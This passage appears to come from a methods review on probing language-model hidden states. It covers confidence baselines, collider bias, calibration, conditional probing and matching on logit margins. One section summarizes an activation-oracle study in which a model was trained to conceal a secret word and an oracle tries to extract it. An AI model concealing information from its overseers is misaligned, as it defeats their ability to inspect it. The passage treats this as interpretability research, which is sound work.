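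When a researcher has no direct measure of difficulty, output confidence is a partial proxy for it. VanderWeele recommends adjusting for a proxy for an unmeasured common cause, and notes that this usually reduces bias but isn't certain to. Some confounding by difficulty will remain after the adjustment, because confidence measures difficulty imperfectly. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this residual confounding.

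Comparing several attempts at one problem avoids the need for a proxy. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens over repeated steps instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its main score, an AUROC, compares passing and failing attempts only within the same problem, so a probe that detects only how hard the problem is would score 0.5. The method needs attempts that differ before the answer, for example in their written reasoning, rather than repeated draws from one hidden state.

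Another approach is to measure how much a probe could gain from the common cause alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed states taken from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position a state came from. As a control, the study shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled successes. A second probe, trained on the shuffled labels, can only learn the success rates. The gap in AUROC between the two probes shows how well the first separates success from failure at the same position.

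### The objection that confidence comes from the hidden state

There is a reasonable objection to calling output confidence a confounder at all:

1. A confounder can't be an effect of the exposure, the supposed cause under study.
2. In a probing study, the hidden state is the exposure and the label is the outcome.
3. The model computes its output confidence from the hidden state.
4. Confidence is therefore an effect of the exposure. It can't be a confounder, and controlling for it is a mistake.

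The medical article *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk* lists the first premise among the usual conditions for a confounder, along with the requirement that the variable doesn't lie on the path from exposure to outcome.

The third premise is exactly true of the last layer but needs a qualification for earlier layers, because later layers also draw on the states at other positions in the text. A phrase early in the prompt can influence both the state at layer 16 and, by a separate route, the final confidence. The state and the confidence then share a common cause as well as a direct link.

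The second premise is the weak one, because it treats the readout's score as an estimate of a causal effect. The score only measures how well the state predicts the label, and neuroscientists define a confound differently for claims about prediction. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, 2018) define it as a variable that correlates with the target, is encoded in the data and isn't of primary interest.

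Snoek and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts gender from brain scans. Men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average, so the classifier could succeed using overall size alone. Its success would then not be evidence of local differences in brain structure. Brain size is a confound here because the scans contain it. They add that whether it counts as a confound depends on the purpose of the study. A researcher interested in overall size would count it as signal, and one who only wanted accurate predictions would have no reason to remove it.

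On this definition, whether the objection to the control holds depends on the researcher's claim. It holds if the claim is that the state contains the choice, because the readout should anticipate the probability that leads to the choice. It fails if the claim is that the state contains more than the output shows, because confidence is in the state and correlates with correctness, but the claim excludes it. If the claim is that a choice is more settled in one condition, the objection holds when "more settled" means that the final preference is stronger and fails when it means that the preference forms earlier.

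For claims about belief, the objection is right that controlling for Δ is risky, but the reason it gives is wrong. The risk arises because Δ is a common effect of the belief and other influences. The objection does hold if a researcher edits the hidden state and measures how the model's answer changes. That experiment does estimate a causal effect, and adjusting for the resulting confidence would remove part or all of it.

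### How controlling for the margin can mislead

Suppose Δ is the model's evidence for A over B plus a response bias, which is a tendency to produce one letter whatever the question. The evidence is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and is always positive when A is the right answer and negative when B is. The bias is +2 (towards A) on half the prompts and −2 (towards B) on the other half, perhaps because of their wording. All eight combinations of evidence and bias are equally common.

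| Evidence for A | Bias towards A | Δ | Model prefers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | A | A |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | A | A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | A | A |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | B | A |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | A | B |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | B | B |
| −3 | 2 | −1 | B | B |
| −3 | −2 | −5 | B | B |

Over the whole set, evidence and bias are unrelated, so a readout that detects only the bias finds the right answer half the time. When Δ is fixed at 1, two cases remain, one with evidence of 3 and a bias of −2, the other with evidence of −1 and a bias of 2. Evidence equals Δ minus bias, so at any fixed Δ, evidence falls as bias rises.

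Matching on c instead of Δ doesn't solve the problem. A margin of 1 corresponds to c = 0.73, and in all four such cases in the table, the right answer is the letter that the bias works against. A readout trained on these four cases to predict the right answer could reach 100% accuracy by detecting the bias and outputting the other letter.

That 100% is good support for the claim that the state contains more than the output shows, because someone who knows both Δ and the bias can work out the evidence. It doesn't support the claim that the readout tracks the model's belief. Holding Δ fixed can also cause the opposite error, making a readout that did track the evidence appear to respond inversely to the bias. Other influences on Δ, or a wider band of matched margins, would weaken these relations without removing them. Because both the evidence and the bias affect Δ, epidemiologists would call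 it a collider, and VanderWeele shows that adjusting for a collider can create statistical bias where there was none.

Varying the bias is usually safer than holding the margin fixed. If a researcher asks each question twice with the letters swapped, a letter bias adds to the evidence for an option in one version and subtracts from it in the other, so averaging the two versions removes the bias. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used this method in some of their tests in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. Swapping the letters didn't remove every bias, because Qwen 2.5 7B also tended to answer "yes" whichever letter stood for it.

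### The logit difference as internal evidence

Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether the logit difference is a loose preference score that happens to predict correctness or reflects the evidence on which the model bases its decision. Good calibration can't distinguish between these possibilities, since either kind of score can be calibrated.

The study borrows its test from neuroscience. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence*, define confidence as the probability that the chosen option is correct given the evidence behind the choice. In the simplest version,

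d = u + ε,

where u is how strongly the stimulus favours one answer, ε is noise, and d is the internal evidence, called the decision variable. The sign of d gives the choice, and a larger |d| means a higher probability of being right. The equation has the same form as the noise model for early layers, but there the noise lay between Δ and a readout. Here it lies between the stimulus and d, and Δ is the candidate for d.

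A person's impression of an image varies slightly from one viewing to the next, but a model computes the same logits each time. To introduce variation, Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each level of stimulus strength that differed only in irrelevant details. In three separate tasks, the model judged which of two side-by-side patches of visual noise had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round.

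If Δ behaves like the decision variable, four patterns should appear:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the image favours it more strongly.
2. Δ itself rises steadily with the signed strength of the stimulus.
3. Among images of equal strength, answers with larger margins are more often right.
4. As images get easier, margins grow on correct answers and shrink on errors.

The last pattern, the folded X, is the least intuitive. An error on an easy image occurs only when the noise pushes d all the way across zero, and the noise will rarely push it much further, so these errors should have small margins.

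Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four patterns on all three tasks. On the contrast task, stimulus strength alone predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.864, the margin alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. The margin therefore contains information about the particular image beyond its nominal difficulty. For the third pattern, the researchers sorted images into four bands of strength, and larger margins still went with higher accuracy within a band. Images in the same band still differ somewhat in difficulty, but this probably matters little, because in a test with another model, Gemma 3 12B, controlling for exact strength as well as band changed the margin's coefficient only from 0.1218 to 0.1214.

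In that test, Qwen had to choose which of two cities has the larger population, so the evidence had to come from memory. It was right on 61.8% of 50,000 pairs and again showed the folded X. But its margin predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.590, so a signal can have the right pattern and still be very noisy.

The slopes below show how the margin changes as the stimulus gets stronger. Units differ between tasks, so only the signs are comparable.

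| Task | Model | Slope on correct answers | Slope on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Qwen 2.5 7B | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Circle size | Qwen 2.5 7B | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| City population | Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| City population | Gemma 3 12B | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Object counts, blurred | Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Object counts, blurred | Gemini Flash 3 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Object existence, blurred | Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.22 | +0.02 |
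| Object existence, blurred | Gemini Flash 3 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

Other models showed some exceptions on the simple visual tasks. Gemma 3's margins on contrast errors stayed flat instead of shrinking. On the shape task, stimulus strength predicted Gemma 4's correctness better than its margin did (0.908 against 0.815). The researchers left out Gemma 4's results for circle size because a response bias had lowered its accuracy to 50.9%.

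Qwen was also biased toward ABOVE on the circle task. When the circles were the same size, it answered BELOW only about 12.5% of the time, and the lower circle had to be about 6% wider before it chose each answer equally often. At small margins, a BELOW answer was therefore more likely to be correct than an ABOVE answer. In this situation, controlling for c leaves information that controlling for p removes.

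### Abstention

In a further experiment on the contrast task, Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen its earlier answer and asked it to give that answer again, or to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct. It abstained on 87.7% of trials. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its original answers.

The margin predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for stimulus strength and 0.843 for both together. The researchers describe the policy as close to optimal because it agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that abstains whenever the margin is below a threshold. But because the model abstained so often, a policy that abstained at the same rate while ignoring the margin would agree with that rule on about 78% of trials. The model was also far stricter than the prompt required, since the answers it withheld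 were right 91.2% of the time. The experiment is convincing evidence that abstention follows the margin, but it doesn't show that the model can apply a stated probability threshold.

### Complex visual reasoning

Not all of the patterns appeared with CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a particular object was present, and blurred the images to make the questions harder. The margin and the amount of blur together still predicted correctness better than blur alone, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. But margins on errors no longer clearly shrank as the images got sharper, and in one case they grew.

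The Qwen part of this result needs some caution. Qwen tended to say yes, so the researchers kept only questions whose right answer was yes for it. On these questions, a bias towards yes would by itself give right answers larger margins than wrong ones. Gemini Flash 3 had no comparable bias and answered both kinds of question, and its margin also improved the predictions.

The missing pattern doesn't prove that Δ has stopped reflecting the model's evidence. The theory needs a signed stimulus strength, and blur doesn't supply one because it removes information without favouring either answer. Blur is also visible in the image. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, simulated ideal observers who could tell how hard each stimulus was. Their confidence rose with clarity on errors as well as on correct answers,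 because an observer who knows that a stimulus is unclear should trust either answer less. Hangya and colleagues' proof that confidence on errors falls as stimuli become clearer assumes that the decision-maker has no such information. Kumaran and colleagues regard the CLEVR result as unresolved.

Finding the folded X doesn't prove much about the underlying computation either. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* shows that several models of confidence produce it, including one in which confidence comes from a separate assessment of the choice. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their tests whether the margin reflects the probability of being right or just the strength of the evidence. To find out, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

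### Is confidence an artefact?

On tasks like the contrast judgements, a readout that becomes more accurate as the margin grows may be tracking the model's evidence about each image, so the margin should not be dismissed as an artefact. Matching on the margin would remove variation in that evidence as well as in difficulty. A researcher concerned only about difficulty should match on stimulus strength instead. In the Qwen results, the margin still had considerable predictive power after stimulus strength was matched.

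But the margin is part of the output, so a readout that recovers it has not found hidden information, even if it reflects the evidence faithfully. Claiming that the state contains more than the output shows still requires the same control for output confidence as before.

The evidence behind the margin may also differ from the evidence the researcher has in mind. Kumaran and colleagues imagine a memory test in which a model must decide which of two items appeared more often during an experiment. If the model can't separate how often each item appeared from how familiar it was beforehand, its decision variable will combine the two. Its confidence could then be appropriate to the combined evidence and still be a poor guide to the right answer. A probe that recovered this variable would accurately measure the model's evidence, but not how often the items had appeared.

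## Calibrated confidence baselines and what hidden states add to them

To claim that a hidden state contains information that the output doesn't, a researcher has to compare a probe with a confidence baseline, the best prediction possible from the output alone. A poor baseline will make almost any probe look informative. The right baseline depends on whether the probe predicts the sampled choice, the greedy choice or correctness.

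### Baselines for sampled and greedy choices

When the choice is sampled, the baseline needs no fitting, because p at the sampling temperature is already the best possible prediction. The main risk is using the wrong temperature. Suppose Δ = 4 and the sampler ran at a temperature of 2, but the researcher computed p at a temperature of 1. The baseline would give A a probability of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.88. A probe trained on the draws could beat this baseline just by learning how often A comes up.

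For the greedy choice, the final output is a perfect predictor, so no probe can beat it. A fairer rival for a layer-16 probe is the logit lens at layer 16, which applies the model's own output map to the same state:

Δ₁₆ = (w_A − w_B) · norm(x₁₆),

where x₁₆ is the hidden state and norm is the final normalization. The lens involves no training on the model's choices. If the probe predicts 83% of them and the lens 81%, the preference already lies mostly along the direction that the output layer uses. If the lens manages only 55%, the probe has found a different direction that predicts the choice. This could be an early form of the preference, or just a feature of the question that tends to go with one answer.

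The lens is at an unfair disadvantage because it has no intercept. If every Δ₁₆ is 3 too high, the lens may predict A on every question even though its scores rank the questions correctly. Fitting a slope and an intercept to Δ₁₆ on the probe's training questions corrects this with only two parameters, compared with the probe's thousands.

### Fitting a temperature for correctness

A baseline for predicting correctness needs labelled data because correctness depends on an answer key. The simplest version is σ(|Δ|/T), with T chosen on separate questions to minimize log loss. Log loss is the average of −ln q, measured in nats, where q is the probability the baseline assigned to the actual outcome.

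At a margin of 4, the baseline predicts 98% accuracy with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2. If the model is right on 88% of such questions, the baseline's average log loss is 0.50 nats with T = 1 and 0.37 with T = 2. The loss is higher with T = 1 because each wrong answer has a loss of 4.0 nats, compared with 2.1 with T = 2.

With two candidates, changing the temperature T does not affect AUROC, because the questions stay in the same order. With more candidates, the order can change. Suppose two questions have four options each. On the first, the preferred option's logit is 1 above the closest alternative and 10 above the other two. On the second, it is 2.5 above all three alternatives. At T = 1, the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.80, so the second question ranks higher. At T = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.54, so the first ranks higher.

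If the label is whether a sampled answer is correct, the baseline should use the calibrated probability of the token the model produced, which can be below 0.5. For greedy answers, σ(|Δ|/T) never falls below 0.5, so no temperature can make it match the model's accuracy on a set of misleading questions that the model gets right 40% of the time. Platt scaling, a logistic regression with a slope and an intercept, can match that accuracy.

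*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares several ways to correct the confidence of an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. The oracle had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. The researchers took the probability of the oracle's answer word as its confidence and fitted the corrections on a random half of 6,000 samples. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, calibration error on the other half was 0.258 with no correction, 0.157 after temperature scaling and 0.018 after Platt scaling. A likely reason Platt scaling did better is that the oracle often gave correct words a probability below 0.5, which temperature scaling can't raise above 0.5.

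Low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score informative, though. Torrielli and colleagues also had the oracle state its confidence as a number, which barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516). A flexible correction still cut the number's calibration error from 0.579 to 0.007, just by learning the oracle's overall accuracy from the labels.

The random halves also used the same 20 secret words. When the researchers instead fitted the corrections on ten words and tested them on the other ten, Platt scaling reduced the error of the answer probability only from 0.172 to 0.128, and temperature scaling slightly increased it. A baseline calibrated on one kind of question may need refitting before it can be used for comparison on another.

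### Measuring the added value

With a calibrated baseline, a researcher can measure what the hidden state adds in five steps:

1. Divide the questions into groups, keeping all answers to one question together.
2. Score each group with a probe trained only on the other groups. These are cross-fitted scores, because no question influences the probe that scores it.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts correctness from confidence alone.
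4. Fit another that uses confidence and the probe's score.
5. Compare the two regressions' AUROC and log loss on questions used to fit neither of them nor the probe.

Without cross-fitting, the probe's scores would be far more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones. A regression fitted on those scores would give them too much weight and do badly on new questions.

Both regressions must be equally able to recalibrate confidence. In the margin-4 case, suppose a researcher instead compares raw confidence with a regression on confidence and an uninformative probe score. The regression can cut the loss from 0.50 to 0.37 nats just by shrinking the confidence, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the improvement to the hidden state. The AUROC would stay the same, which is one reason to report both measures. If the model has a letter bias, both regressions should also include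 the letter it chose.

For an interval, the researcher draws questions at random with replacement, recalculates the gain, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gains form the interval. Drawing whole questions rather than single answers matters when the model answered each question several times, since those answers tend to be right or wrong together. (Partial correlation and residualized labels serve a similar purpose by removing the part that confidence predicts.)

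### Conditional probing

The procedure above trains the probe without confidence as an input, so the probe may use much of its capacity to reconstruct it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead include the baseline in the probe's input. If B is the baseline and h the hidden state, their measure is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is performance on test data, the brackets join two inputs into one vector, and 0 is a vector of zeros in place of the state. The probe needs to find in h only what B lacks. The usual alternative, Perf(h) − Perf(B), penalizes the state for lacking information that the baseline already has.

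Suppose a model answers 400 questions, 100 in each row of the table. A probe can read the feature from the hidden state.

| Confidence | Feature in the state | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Present | 95 |
| High | Absent | 85 |
| Low | Present | 75 |
| Low | Absent | 45 |

A predictor that uses only the overall accuracy of 75% has a log loss of 0.562 nats. The loss falls to 0.499 with the confidence level, 0.535 with the feature, and 0.468 with both. The conditional measure of what the hidden state adds is the drop in loss from adding the feature to confidence, which is 0.031 nats. Subtracting the feature's loss from the confidence level's loss instead gives −0.036 nats, which wrongly suggests that the state adds nothing. AUROC is 0.70 for confidence, 0.63 for the feature, and 0.77 for both.

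Hewitt and colleagues found that the choice of measure changed a result about ELMo, an older language model with an input layer and two further layers. They trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech. By subtraction, the first layer improved on the input layer by 0.20 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats) and the second improved on it by 0.16, which suggests that later processing loses grammatical information. The conditional figures were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which reduces the decline between layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Half of the apparent decline therefore concerned information already available from the word itself.

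### Why the predictor has to be limited

In Shannon's sense, a hidden state contains no information about correctness that the question text lacks, because the model computes the state from the text. A predictor with unlimited computing power could run the same computation. Similarly, the last hidden state determines Δ, so confidence adds no information to it. But a linear probe can't compute |Δ| from the state, so it may improve considerably when given |Δ| as an extra input.

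Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document. In Shannon's sense, it contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, because an unlimited reader could break the code. They therefore use a measure of usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. If V is the family, such as all linear probes, then H_V(Y | B) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from B. The information that the state adds is

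I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

Computation can increase usable information, just as decrypting a document makes its topic easier to identify. A gain of 0.03 nats for linear probes might therefore shrink or disappear for a neural network that can extract more from the baseline. The choice of V also affects how to supply the baseline. If V is linear and B is the signed difference Δ, the probe can't compute |Δ| and will miss most of the information about correctness in the output, so the researcher should supply |Δ| directly.

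### Question difficulty in a looped model

The gain also depends on what else the baseline contains. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered 599 logic puzzles four times each, with written reasoning. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A linear probe on the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be right. Kirin used only responses that had not stated an answer by then.

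Token confidence in this study means the average and lowest log-probabilities of those 48 tokens. It measures how predictable the wording was rather than how strongly the model preferred an answer, so it is a weaker baseline than c would be when the model answers. Kirin later repeated the test on 1,164 harder puzzles and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the probe covered the first 96 tokens. The table shows AUROCs for predicting correctness.

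| Questions | Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First puzzles | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Harder puzzles | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Harder puzzles | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
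| GSM8K | Token confidence and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

In the first two rows, the hidden states score the same with and without token confidence because of an error that Kirin found and corrected. The combined probe first compressed all its inputs with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The inputs included 24,576 numbers from the hidden states and a handful of surface features, such as token confidence, so the compression almost eliminated the surface features. In an earlier set of puzzles, they kept 0.011% of the weight.

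The mistake turned a conditional comparison back into a subtraction (0.758 − 0.515 = 0.243). In the third row, it would have produced a gain of about 0.002 instead of 0.053. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the hidden states and adding the surface features afterwards.

Much of the initial gain came from leaving difficulty out of the baseline. On the first puzzles, prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required gave an AUROC of 0.686 without hidden states. Adding these to the baseline and correcting the compression reduced the gain to 0.073 (interval −0.014 to 0.162). Kirin ran this check after seeing the first result, so the harder puzzles were a new test with the analysis fixed in advance. The question features were prompt length, number of reasoning steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

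The resulting gain of 0.053 is inconclusive. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, and the result changed slightly with how the software broke ties when dividing the questions into groups. Across 31 random tie orders, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

Difficulty was only part of the explanation, however. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same harder puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token confidence and question features. But a simple classifier that used only the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Kirin also found that the probe succeeded mainly in pairs where the wrong answer would come first, so both methods may have detected that the model was moving too quickly to an answer.

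Adding the probe to a stronger baseline gave no measurable improvement. Kirin tested whether the probe could help decide which finished answers to withhold, using a baseline that included each answer's length, token probabilities and agreement with the other answers to the same question. It measured the area under the curve of error rate against share of answers kept. On the harder puzzles, adding the probe changed this area by −0.0004, with an interval from −0.0014 to 0.0005. The probe still had the advantage of being available much earlier.

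### Dividing the explained variance

Another way to compare hidden states with confidence is to put both in one regression and divide the explained variance between them. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems such as "44 + 22 =" and their equivalents in words. The median accuracy of its 13 models was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

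The researchers first identified each model's "numeric circuit", the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers on the numeric problems. They then measured how strongly each problem written in words engaged these units. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used a linear regression to predict correctness from this measure, two linear probes, the average log-probability of the model's answer, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before answering.

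| Format | Variance explained by the numeric circuit | Variance explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit measure matched or exceeded both probes in every language. However, de Varda and colleagues trained the probes only on numeric problems, where they did very well (cross-validated AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92), while the regression tested them on problems written in words. The result therefore doesn't show that probes generally add little to confidence.

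The percentages also don't measure how much each predictor adds to the others. The method enters the predictors in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the explained variance. If two identical predictors together explain 20%, each gets 10%, although neither adds anything to the other. The circuit measure remained statistically significant in all three languages with the other four predictors in the regression, which is better evidence that it adds something. But the regression assumes that accuracy changes linearly with entropy. If the true relationship is curved, another predictor can appear useful by making up for the poor fit.

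### Input-only baselines

A probe can also succeed by picking up features of the question that have little to do with how the model processed it. An input-only baseline measures how well such features alone predict the probe's target. This baseline can be a text classifier, like the one Kirin used, or a probe at layer 0, where the vectors represent individual tokens before the model has combined them.

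*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used layer-0 probes to re-examine experiments in which models seemed to report on their own hidden states. In one of these experiments, researchers had split sentences into two groups according to each sentence's hidden state along a particular direction. They then showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label a new sentence. Success looked like evidence that the model could monitor its own activations.

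For directions found by principal component analysis, Singh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the same labels from each sentence's average layer-0 vector. Given the same number of examples, the probes were usually at least as accurate as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The models' success therefore didn't require access to their hidden states.

A second experiment used false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Each case had one of three labels, depending on how easily the original answer (Paris) or the contrary answer (Rome) could be decoded from the model's hidden states. The input-only probe used just the layer-0 vectors for "France" and "Rome".

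| Model | Answer | Accuracy of always guessing the largest group | Model's accuracy | Input-only probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Original | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | Contrary | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Original | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Contrary | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

This comparison is less convincing than the first because the probes had 450 training examples and the models had 30. For the contrary answer, neither the probes nor the models did better than always guessing the largest group, although the balanced training examples made that baseline harder to beat.

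Singh and colleagues argue that a proper test of access to hidden states needs labels that have low mutual information with the text and high mutual information with the state. Taken literally, this is impossible for a model with fixed weights, because the text determines the state, which determines the label, so the text contains all the information about the label. The condition makes sense only if it refers to usable information, meaning that a limited predictor can infer the labels from the state but not from the text.

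For a correctness probe, the input-only baseline and the confidence baseline rule out different explanations. If the probe outperforms a classifier that sees only the input text, this suggests that the model's processing made some information easier to decode, but that information could still be the model's output confidence. A probe that outperforms the confidence baseline may still only be recognizing hard questions.

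### What random-label control tasks test

Many probing studies include a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels instead of the real ones. If each word or question keeps the same random label throughout the training and test data, a high score shows that the probe can memorize. If every test case is new and its label is independent, the score should be at chance, and a higher score suggests a problem with the data or the scoring.

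Kirin ran such a control on a separate task, in which probes picked the best of several candidate answers. Chance was 0.28, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.33 to 0.42, for reasons Kirin could not identify. It therefore makes sense to compare each real probe with its own control rather than with chance. At layer 8, the real probe beat its control by only 0.06 on the model's first pass through its layers and by 0.19 on the fourth.

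In the experiment with labelled sentences, Singh and colleagues took some of the directions from a probe trained to detect ethical violations. They then shuffled the violation labels and retrained the probe, which produced a direction with no obvious meaning. The models' accuracy at predicting the new groups fell close to that of always guessing the larger group. This suggests that the models had relied on the sentences' ethical content to predict the original groups. But a meaningless direction may also be much harder to learn from a few examples, so the failure doesn't prove that the models lacked access to it.

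Control tasks of this kind don't test whether a probe relies on output confidence. Suppose a probe recovers only |Δ| and has an AUROC of 0.78 for correctness. Shuffling the labels removes their relationship to |Δ| and to everything else, so the control's AUROC is about 0.50. The probe passes the test even though it recovers nothing beyond output confidence.

A more useful control would shuffle labels only among questions with similar confidence. Confident answers would still be labeled correct more often, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn that relationship and little else. Its score would show how much of the original probe's performance could be explained by confidence.

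## Comparing decisions at matched confidence

Confidence baselines help show whether a hidden state contains more information than the output. Some researchers instead want to know whether a model's decisions are easier to read in one condition than another, such as with and without a hint. They need to compare cases in which the model ended up equally confident.

Suppose a layer-16 readout follows the margin-plus-noise model with τ = 2, so its score is the margin Δ plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. In condition X, 80% of the cases have a margin of 4 (c = 0.98) and 20% have a margin of 0.4 (c = 0.60). Condition Y reverses these proportions.

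| Condition | Share at margin 4 | Accuracy at margin 4 | Accuracy at margin 0.4 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Y | 20% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Either one, with an even mix | 50% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

At each margin, the readout is equally accurate in both conditions. The overall accuracies differ by 24 percentage points, but the difference disappears when both conditions have the same mix of margins. A researcher who looked only at the first two figures in the last column might mistake the difference for evidence that choices form earlier in X.

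### Margins and overlap

The first step is to compute Δ for every case from the model's final logits. Matching cases on the readout's own layer-16 score instead of Δ would be a mistake, because it would partly equalize what is being tested.

The next step is to plot the margins in both conditions. If a hint pushes nearly every margin above 6 and the unhinted margins all stay below 2, the two conditions have no equally confident cases to compare, and weighting can't create them. If the margins partly overlap, the comparison covers only the shared range. For example, if 30% of the hinted cases have larger margins than any unhinted case, the matched result doesn't apply to those cases, and the hint may have affected them most.

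### Discarding cases or reweighting them

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 cases in each condition. The simplest way to match them is to keep 200 randomly chosen cases at each margin in each condition, which discards 60% of the data. The alternative is to keep every case and weight it by its margin's target share divided by that margin's actual share. For an even mix, high-margin cases in X get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and low-margin cases get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

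Reweighting reduces the standard error of Y's matched accuracy from 1.8 percentage points to 1.0. It barely helps for X, because most of the uncertainty comes from the low-margin cases, and X has only 200 of those under either method. Researchers who discard cases instead can repeat the random selection and average the results. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, a brain-imaging study, used 100 random subsamples to balance the direction of response and the task rule.

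The choice of target mix matters if the conditions really differ. If X had a 10-point advantage at low margins and none at high margins, the matched difference would be 8 points with Y's mix and 2 points with X's.

After matching, |Δ| alone should not predict which condition a case came from. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* describes a similar check, which tests whether sex and recruitment site still predict the label after its corrections.

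### Why wide bands fail

Real margins take many values, so researchers have to group them into bands or pair cases with similar margins. Bands of rounded probability can hide large differences. The table shows how much the accuracy of the τ = 2 readout varies within each band.

| Confidence c | Margin | Readout accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.41 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.41 to 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
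| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.85 to 1.39 | 0.66 to 0.76 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.39 to 2.20 | 0.76 to 0.86 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2.20 and above | 0.86 to 1 |

The top band has no upper limit on the margin. If X's cases in that band have margins of 6 and Y's have margins of 2.5, the readout scores over 0.99 on X and 0.89 on Y, even though a researcher using these bands would call the two sets of cases matched. The problem is worse for noisier readouts. With τ = 4, which might describe an earlier layer, accuracy ranges from 0.71 to 1 in the top band but from 0.50 to 0.54 in the bottom band.

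Matching on Δ itself is therefore better. A researcher can pair each case in X with one in Y whose margin differs by no more than δ. Under the noise model, a mismatch of δ changes accuracy by at most about 0.4δ/τ, so with τ = 2, setting δ to 0.1 keeps the resulting error to about 2 percentage points. Matching on Δ requires the original logits or log-probabilities, because a probability saved to two decimal places rounds to 1.00 for every margin above 5.3.

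### Balancing letters and training the readout

Two conditions can have identical margins but different shares of A and B. At low margins, the biased readout described earlier would seem 11 points more accurate in a condition where the model prefers A 80% of the time than in one where it prefers each letter equally often. To prevent this, the researcher gives A and B equal weight within each band of each condition.

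Training can also introduce a difference. A readout trained only on X gets four times as many high-margin cases as one trained only on Y, and may end up with better weights for that reason alone. Training a single readout on matched cases from both conditions avoids the problem. If the study needs separate readouts, their training sets should have the same size and the same mix of margins.

The hinted and unhinted versions of a question belong in the same fold (one of the groups used in turn as test data). Otherwise, the readout could learn the question's answer from one version and reuse it when tested on the other.

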